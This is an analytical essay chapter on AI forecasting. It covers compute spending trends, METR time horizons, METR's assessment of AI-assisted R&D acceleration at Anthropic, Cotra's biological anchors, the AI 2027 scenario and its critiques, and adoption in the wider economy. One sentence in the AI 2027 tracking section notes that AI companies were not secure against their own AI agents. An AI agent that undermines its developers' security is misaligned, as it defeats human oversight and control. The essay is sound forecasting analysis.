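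| Year | Spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 |
| 2026 | 29 |
| 2027 | 117 |
| 2028 | 469 |
| 2029 | 1,876 |
| 2030 | 7,506 |

One more year would take it to about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing power over about ten years, and spending on the path in the table would use up that sum before the end of 2028. So spending growth has to slow within a few years, unless AI makes the economy much larger.

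Proponents can point out that customers have so far paid for the growth. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 that Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* covers. Much of the increase comes from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year and becoming a larger share of the total. Rising revenue makes a sudden loss of funding less likely in the near term, but the size of the economy would limit eightfold growth even sooner than fourfold growth. About 80% of Anthropic's commitments fall due whether or not it uses the capacity, so a bad year for sales could hurt the company.

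The supply of training text is limited too. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the world's public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Companies can have models write new training material, and reinforcement learning needs problems rather than text. But both work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. There is no equally easy way to check work that calls for taste or judgment.

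Reinforcement learning may also have been a one-time boost. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast pace will end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. Suppose a company devotes 5% of its computing power to reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold each year, while its total budget grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share then grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and reaches 100% in a little over three years. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

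None of these limits implies that progress will stop. *Straight lines on graphs*, by Joel Becker of METR, describes a simple model he worked on with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin of what happens when computing power grows more slowly. The model assumes that improvements in algorithms also depend on computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Suppose the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, and horizons double every four months. If computing power then grew half as fast, horizons would double every eight months. Starting from 40-hour tasks, AI systems would reach month-long tasks (167 hours) after 16 months instead of eight, and year-long tasks (2,000 hours) after 45 months instead of 23.

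A slowdown can therefore delay distant targets much longer than near ones. Becker now suspects that AI systems will reach remarkable milestones before any slowdown has a significant effect. He also notes that the model could be too pessimistic, because some algorithmic improvements may not need more computing power and AI systems may do more of the research.

### The "hitting a wall" dispute

The best-known prediction of a break is Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law had begun to, and that they measured word prediction rather than comprehension, which was what mattered. He thought the field might already be close to diminishing returns and recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts.

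As a forecast of capabilities, this did badly. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much stronger than its predecessors, and by 2026 models were scoring above 97% on research-level mathematics problems. Marcus was more accurate about the method. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off, and by then OpenAI had already turned to reasoning models. Today's agents also rely heavily on calculators, search tools and programs that they write and run, which Marcus counts as support for the hybrid systems he recommended. His complaint about reliability also still applies. But anyone who read "a wall" in the natural way, as meaning that AI systems would stop improving, was misled.

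Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument more carefully in *AI scaling myths* (2024). They pointed out that scaling laws describe prediction error, and that no comparable pattern describes new abilities. They added that developers seemed to be near the limit of good training text, and that competition was pushing them towards smaller, cheaper models. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

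Nobody has tested that last claim, because developers soon stopped relying on scale alone. In this sense Narayanan and Kapoor understood the situation well. In December 2024, they and Benedikt Ströbl also expected extra computation at answer time to help most on tasks where answers are clearly right or wrong, and the strongest gains since then have come in programming and mathematics. Their emphasis on smaller models has held up less well, since Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced the larger Mythos models. Their argument also gave little help in predicting when a slowdown would come. A reader who accepted all of it in mid-2024 would have had no particular reason to expect AI systems to improve as much as they did over the next two years.

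### Luck or law

If one driver after another has arrived in time, the process may produce them, or the field may have been lucky. Two or three successes can't show which, because two in a row would happen a quarter of the time even if each new driver had only a 50% chance of arriving in time. But thousands of researchers with very large budgets are looking for the next one, so the chances are probably better than for a discovery that has to be made by accident.

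Becker doesn't try to identify the next driver. He says most people who trust straight lines began as sceptics and changed their minds only after the lines repeatedly proved more accurate than their own guesses. He adds that AI may progress at a similar rate in different fields even where its levels of ability are far apart. His starting assumption is that writing quality and research taste improve about as fast as other abilities, doubling every three to seven months, although AI systems are much weaker at them today than at competitive programming.

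Becker is unusually doubtful about the evidence for acceleration. He suspects that reinforcement learning contributed less to the bend around 2024 than many people think. He suggests instead that test tasks have come to resemble the tasks that companies train on, so the measured progress is real but covers a narrowing range of work. He adds that some of the harder tasks suit AI systems especially well, for instance by letting them check their score as often as they like. With only about 20 effective data points, the bend could also have been "dumb luck".

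Luck has become a weaker explanation since then, as Becker said it would if more data pointed the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can finish week-long tasks. If time horizons had grown from o3's at METR's original doubling time of about seven months, they would have reached only about ten hours by then. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but even people who extrapolated the original trend exactly underestimated progress.

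The idea that test scores describe a narrowing range of work has held up better. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed on real internal tasks. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* calculates from these figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction for faulty tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from capability indexes are more than 30 times longer. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. This slower growth counts against Becker's assumption that slopes are similar everywhere. However, four months is a short period, and researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them.

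### Moore's law, solar power and airspeed

When people can't agree on the causes, they often ask what happened to similar trends. The answer depends heavily on which trends they consider similar.

Moore's law is the favourite comparison of people who expect progress to continue. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. The trend lasted for decades while engineers changed how they made chips many times, so it's a good precedent for a trend continuing when one method replaces another. Its definition also loosened, and a reader of Becker's post quotes Moore's remark that people had come to use the name for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on a logarithmic chart. Clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s while the number of transistors kept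 growing, so a forecaster who had extrapolated clock speeds would have been wrong even though the technology was still improving.

Sustaining the trend also took a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law therefore supports the expectation that AI will keep improving as long as the research effort keeps growing, but gives much less support to the expectation that the trend will continue without that growth.

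Solar power is a precedent for distrusting predictions of a plateau, since official forecasters repeatedly predicted one that didn't happen. Solar kept growing because each doubling of the number of panels ever made lowered their price by around 20%, which attracted more buyers. AI has a similar feedback loop when better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. But the price of solar panels fell as the industry grew, whereas the cost of training a leading AI model has risen.

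The airspeed record, Alexander's example of a real plateau, supports the opposite default, because it stopped rising when the next generation of engines was no longer worth the money. AI could plateau for a similar reason, even if better models were technically possible. Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, says that 20–30% slower improvement wouldn't change the economics of the business, because today's models are already good enough for the existing market and the shortage is in computing power. Menlo profits if people believe this, but if he's right, companies may eventually prefer to use their chips to serve customers rather than to train smarter models.

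The airspeed comparison is probably the most useful for finding signs of a break, because it draws attention to who pays for the next generation and why. At the end of 2026, funding is still coming in quickly, which favours the other two comparisons for the next year or two, but the table of Anthropic's spending is a reason not to rely on them for ten years.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these analogies involve human researchers. If AI systems speed up AI research, progress could accelerate even though the other drivers are slowing. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, looking for evidence of this. Its staff saw unreleased models' scores, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

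METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is partly based on scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which have risen 1.9 times as fast, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the change, and tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

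If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI assistance added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. But the total itself is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Naam plausibly explains the lower figure by noting that Anthropic started behind its rivals, so much of its faster improvement on the public record came from catching up. A forecast for the whole field should therefore give more weight to 1.4 than to 1.9, although unreleased models at other companies could change the 1.4 figure too.

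Direct evidence suggests that AI helps researchers, but it is hard to tell how much it speeds up research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Anthropic also reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, though it acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues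 at METR disagree with him.

METR lists several ways it could be wrong. The index relies on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In the other direction, some growth rates rose further just before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated practical gains. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in this conclusion.

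Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves readers dependent on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment for such work, according to the news agency AP, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

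### AI assistance or more spending?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. In Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration, and how much of the gain came from AI remains open. Input growth must have sped up for this explanation to hold, because steady growth in spending would produce only a steady rise on the index. The revenue figures make that believable, since the money available to the leading companies has been growing faster each year.

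This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about training computation. A company also uses computing power for experiments, in which researchers try out ideas before a large training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, builds a similar objection on this difference. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of progress is proportional to

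$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing power})^{0.45}.$$

Suppose AI doubles what researchers can do. With the same computing power, progress speeds up by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46. But the researchers now have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to double their computing power as well. If it does, progress speeds up by another factor of $2^{0.45}$, or about 1.37. Together, the two factors double the pace. In proportional terms, AI accounts for 55% of that doubling and computing power for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, reports that applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to computing power, leaving 20% for other causes.

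The weak point is the assumption that extra computing power always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers, so it may have given researchers much less than a proportional increase. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, but he doubts that it rises so steeply. One Anthropic researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck but ideas and computing power still were, which fits Tadepalli's view that the company needed both.

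The disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI also indirectly caused the acceleration that came from that computing power. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because continued acceleration will be expensive if it requires more chips each time. On Greenblatt's formula, making researchers ten times as productive without giving them more computing power would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. A slowdown in spending should reduce the acceleration less if METR's 80% is right than if Tadepalli's 44% is. To judge between the two estimates, outsiders would need to know how fast Anthropic's computing power for experiments has grown, and whether progress slows when that growth does.

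## Turning trends into a date: biological anchors and AI 2027

A trend line gives a date for transformative AI only once someone decides how high it has to go. The worked extrapolation of METR's time horizons ended at a month of full-time work, a target chosen for convenience. Nobody has built a transformative system, so past data can't show what level one would need, and forecasters have to justify a level some other way. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra did this by comparing AI training with brains and evolution. *AI 2027* used a guess at the time horizon an AI system would need to take over the programming at an AI company.

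### Biological anchors

Cotra wrote her report at Open Philanthropy to estimate when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative system. She had to estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take and how fast the number that someone could afford would grow. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten.

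She estimated the requirement from several biological reference points, which she called anchors. The simplest is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, a common estimate, 30 years of brain activity comes to about $10^{24}$ operations, only ten times as much as GPT-3's training. The largest anchor is the computation of all the animal brains in evolutionary history, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Cotra put most of her weight on anchors between these two, for which she estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. The answer depends on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If that takes an hour instead of a second, each lesson takes 3,600 times as much computation. She made the calculation for periods from seconds to years and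 averaged the results, weighting each anchor by how plausible she found it.

The affordable number of operations grows because companies spend more and chips get cheaper. Multiplying this growth by the gain from better algorithms gives the growth of "effective compute". If a transformative system needs $R$ times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and the affordable amount grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait is

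$$\frac{\log R}{\log g} \text{ years}.$$

| Requirement compared with GPT-3 | Wait at 3.6-fold growth a year | Wait at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| A million times as much | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |
| A billion times as much | 16.2 years | 8.7 years |
| A trillion times as much | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |

Cotra's median date, around 2053, was later than anything in the table because she expected growth to slow eventually and gave some weight to even larger requirements. The growth rate matters a lot in the table. Tripling it cuts every wait almost in half, while making the requirement a thousand times larger adds about five years at the slower rate. Alexander found that the choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little in Cotra's model, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days would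 barely have changed the date.

### The parameter that failed

The two growth rates in the table are Cotra's forecast and Epoch AI's later estimate of what happened. Alexander took the comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 graded a later version of the model. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She made a fairly small mistake in ignoring the lengthening of training runs, and a large one in expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. The algorithm error accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale.

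Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but had no such target for a system that nobody had built. Her argument was reasonable, but later research showed that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

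On the same logarithmic scale, about 70% of the error in her algorithm forecast came from relying on the study and 30% from her adjustment. The study's own figure, a halving every 16 months, is an improvement of about 68% a year, which would also have been far too low.

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch's growth rates, Davidson's version gives 2030. Alexander considers this a success for the method, because correcting one or two numbers produces a date that most forecasters now find plausible. But those forecasters look at many of the same trends, so their agreement with the corrected model isn't an independent check. Crox could test how fast effective compute had grown, but nobody can yet test how much of it a transformative system needs. Only the lowest estimates have been ruled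 out, since companies have trained models with far more than $10^{24}$ operations without transforming society.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, rejected Cotra's approach. By Alexander's account, he distrusted the anchors and expected a change in methods too large to count as ordinary algorithmic progress, like the one that made aeroplanes possible between 1900 and 1920. Alexander thinks no such change has happened, and that even reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, were too small a change to qualify. Yudkowsky's other argument has held up better. He said that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. This is a good reason to put more probability on early dates, whatever the model's median. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the date that is now a typical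 median forecast.

Other critics came closer to identifying the model's actual fault. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that much of the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and that its forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had entered important quantities as single values instead of ranges, which made the model's final range too narrow. *AI 2027* later had the same problem.

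### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years in detail and has two possible endings, one in which AI development slows down and one in which companies and countries race. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI systems pass human level around the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028, while China steals the leading American model and an arms race begins.

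The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' most likely year, but their medians were later. One critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found this an odd way to brand a warning, since the authors thought the event would probably happen after 2027.

A separate timelines model supported the story. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. The simpler of its two versions started with METR's 80% time horizon, then about 15 minutes, and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave substantial weight both to exponential growth and to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

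They also had to say what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster chose 1.5 months and another chose ten years. Before any speed-up of research, the waits from April 2025 are:

| Time horizon required | Number of doublings | Wait on the exponential curve | Wait on the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
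| Infinite | – | never | 45 months |

The two requirements differ by a factor of 80. This moves the date by more than two years on the exponential curve but by only eight months on the superexponential one. The choice of threshold therefore matters little to someone who is sure that growth is superexponential. Anyone less sure has to settle both the threshold and the shape of the curve, because each affects how much the other matters.

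The model then shortened these waits to account for AI systems helping with AI research, and helping more as they approached the threshold. The team preferred a more complicated version, which began with a guess about when AI systems would reach top scores on a set of machine-learning research problems. It then added time for the ways real work is harder, such as larger projects and less feedback.

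### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code in June 2025 and published a long critique of the model. Part of it dealt with the shape of the superexponential curve, which the team had chosen with little argument. The curve's doubling times add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting value, even if AI systems could handle only nanosecond tasks in 2025. titotal also drew six curves that were defensible on the data then available. Their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

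titotal also objected that the model entered the 10% as an exact value, although few numbers affected the result more. The starting time horizon had no range either, despite METR's wide error bars. And when titotal ran the code backwards, it implied that AI research was going about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated elsewhere that AI tools had sped up research by only 3% to 30%.

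The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later published a full reply, AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The odd result for 2022 came mostly from a bug, and fixing it made the median date nine months later. After corrections by titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson, and the team itself, the simpler model's median with Eli Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team presented these changes as normal for a young field, but they are large for a model that many readers had taken as the research behind the story.

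The team conceded that its argument about the curve had been underdeveloped, but said it should have given superexponential growth even more weight than the original 45%. If an AI system were better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in a finite time. The team also argued that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do. An AI system that can manage a 1,000-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year one.

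If AI systems become better than people at everything, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But that faster growth could start when the horizon is a week or when it is ten years, and the argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. It therefore gives little support for assuming that, from a horizon of 15 minutes onwards, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

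The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such a model at all. titotal didn't want people to base important decisions on a model with weak evidence behind it, and advised making plans that would work across a wide range of futures. Lifland replied that people can't avoid assumptions about timing. Someone who starts law school because AI forecasts are too speculative has in effect assumed that AGI is far away. He's right about that, and publishing a model at least lets critics find its bugs. But people can follow titotal's planning advice without a better forecast. The team agreed with that advice, and added only that such plans should also work if AGI comes soon.

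### Changing the model and the threshold

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo had founded to write the scenario, replaced its timelines model. The new model forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", defined as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. Newspapers reported the revision as a delay. Kokotajlo's forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, though he pointed out that his forecast was already later than 2027 when the scenario appeared.

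The new model also depends heavily on one uncertain parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. In his note for METR, Kwa observed that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and he says there is little data on it. The 22-year range is about as large as the error in Cotra's forecast, which also came mostly from one parameter, algorithmic progress. Researchers could measure algorithmic progress a few years later, but measuring how the difficulty of doublings changes would require many precise estimates of long time horizons, which METR has struggled to produce.

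Kwa also doubts that very long time horizons have a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, while people usually do months-long work together. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager for three years, or that it can do a three-year project alone. METR has no tasks that would settle which. Even today's horizons depend on which tasks count as typical. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter on the ordinary internal work of AI companies. A threshold of "one month" could therefore refer to very different levels of ability.

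By August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead largely agreed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they admitted that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They gave most weight instead to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so their simple version assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The number of doublings needed is

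$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 4.2,$$

which takes about 21 months and gives May 2028.

This threshold is less of a problem. If an automated coder required an uplift of 32, as the full model suggests, the date would move by less than four months. The trouble is that nobody knows what the uplift is now. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, probably too low because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4, and employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. Keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers, the date depends on the present uplift as follows:

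| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings to reach 20 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The update also used revenue to measure progress, on the assumption that the leading company would be earning some recognisable amount by the time it had an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. He says he guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. But he supplied all the guesses himself, and the three authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, so the agreement is only modest evidence for that date.

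### How AI 2027 is tracking

In the same update, the three authors compared the scenario with events and judged that real progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75%, three months of progress in the scenario takes four months in reality. They calculated that if that pace continued, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

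The scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was fairly accurate, but the next, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. In that chapter, the Chinese government brings its AI projects together and makes computing power a priority. The authors think they would have heard by now if this had happened. Chinese models were roughly as far behind as predicted, at about four months by one index compared with six in the scenario. The scenario's leading American company also protects itself against top criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but the authors note that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't even secure against their own AI agents. The biggest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't grown at all on the survey the authors had chosen, though they now wonder whether it was the right survey.

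By contrast, AI companies' revenue exceeded the forecast. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion, roughly 70% more. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, a fair assessment of a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction.

The scenario's successes in 2025 and 2026 required AI systems to keep improving quickly and customers to keep paying for them. They are strong evidence against forecasts of a stall, but much weaker evidence against simply extending METR's straight line, which also implied rapid improvement through 2026. *AI 2027* differs from that extension by claiming that automated coding will speed up research so much that superintelligence follows within about a year. It places those events in 2027 and early 2028,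 so Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 can't confirm them. The successes also don't make the rest of the timetable reliable. Extending a 75% pace to later events assumes that they will lag by the same proportion as the earlier ones, but ordinary investment and research drove the earlier events, while the later ones depend on AI systems doing the research.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November was more relevant, because it estimated how much AI was already speeding up research. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In August the same measure had been further behind the scenario than the others, so either research sped up a great deal in three months or at least one of the estimates was far off. The forecasters' model had also done badly,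 since even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November.

They then tried several ways of forecasting a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than an automated coder. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave a date between July and September 2027, while extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures in their old model that matched the new estimate gave a median of February 2027. That last date deserves the least trust because it comes from a small minority of runs of a model that had just made a large error they couldn't explain.

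Lifland's experience shows how little the formal model determines a forecaster's date. In 2025 the model's preferred version gave him a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and forecast 2030 instead. In August 2026 he was glad he had departed from the model, because 2030 looked closer to the truth. By November he expected a milestone harder than the superhuman coder in 2027.

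Other readers of METR's report reacted less strongly. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. But if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3, the low end of METR's estimate, AI's 80% share would be a factor of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026 before the report came out.

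## From capability to consequences

If the 2027 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues come true, an AI company will have a system good enough to replace its researchers. Predicting how much people outside the company would notice that year requires a separate forecast, which could be wrong even if the first one is right.

Before an AI system that scores well on tests can change the economy, it has to prove reliable at real work and firms have to adopt it. Firms usually have to reorganise their work around it before they gain much. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, used email as an example of the gap between test scores and economic change. By METR's measure, the best AI systems in spring 2025 could do tasks that take a person about an hour. Most emails take less time than that, yet writing them was still a large part of billions of people's lives.

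### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that after seeing a strong test result, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the system will also be reliable at real work. If it is, the forecaster gives a 50% chance that most firms in the industry will adopt it within ten years. If they do, there is a 40% chance that they will reorganise enough to change employment or output noticeably. The chance of the whole sequence is

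$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.16.$$

Someone who finds each step fairly believable may be surprised that the total is only 16%, which is a good reason to do the calculation. But it works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Forecasters often estimate the steps separately instead, and the product is then too low if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that AI is equally likely to turn out broadly capable or narrow:

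| Step | If AI is broadly capable | If AI is narrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable at real work | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Widely adopted | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Work reorganised | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 53% | 1% | 27% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 16% again, but the true chance is 27%. Success at the first step is evidence that AI is broadly capable, which makes the later steps more likely. The correct probabilities to multiply are 80%, 56% and 61%.

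There may also be other routes to the same result. A new company built around the system might take customers from existing firms that never adopt it. If that has a 10% chance when the first route fails, the total rises from 16% to 24%. The forecaster chooses the number of steps. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a total probability of only 35%, so a sceptic can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

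### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. This was a forecast about capability, though his advice made sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, overstates it as a prediction that the profession would be gone in five years.

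In an interview in June 2026, Hinton called the prediction "way early" and gave two reasons why it had failed. First, demand for scans is elastic: when AI helps radiologists read scans faster, each scan costs less, and hospitals do more of them. Second, he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Hinton says AI is now replacing this kind of work, but most radiologists do other things as well.

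The second reason probably matters more. Suppose reading accounts for 30% of the cost of a scan and AI halves the time it takes, so the price falls by 15%. If radiologists did nothing but read, hospitals would need twice as many scans to keep them busy, and a 15% price cut rarely doubles demand. But if reading takes only 40% of a radiologist's time, halving it frees a fifth of the working day, and 25% more scans would fill that time. An ageing population could produce that much extra demand without any fall in price. Hinton's first reason is more persuasive where a shortage of radiologists causes long waits, because faster reading then leads directly to more scans.

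Townhall reports that the number of radiologists should grow by about 26% over the coming decades. That is also a forecast, so it can't show whether Hinton was wrong about the profession or just too early.

Driverless cars were held up at an earlier step. In 2010 Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made a bet about the future of autonomous vehicles, which Lee won when it came due in March 2026. Google's cars were already driving themselves on Californian roads at the time of the bet, with a person ready to take over. A demonstration needs only one good trip, but a commercial service has to be about as safe as human drivers, and Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death.

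By 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Any forecast that this was impossible was wrong, but so was any forecast that most people would have stopped driving by then, since Waymo had only thousands of cars in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles. Driving may be too pessimistic a guide to office work, though, because a programmer can test code before anyone relies on it, while a car has to get each decision right as it happens.

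### Programmers with and without AI

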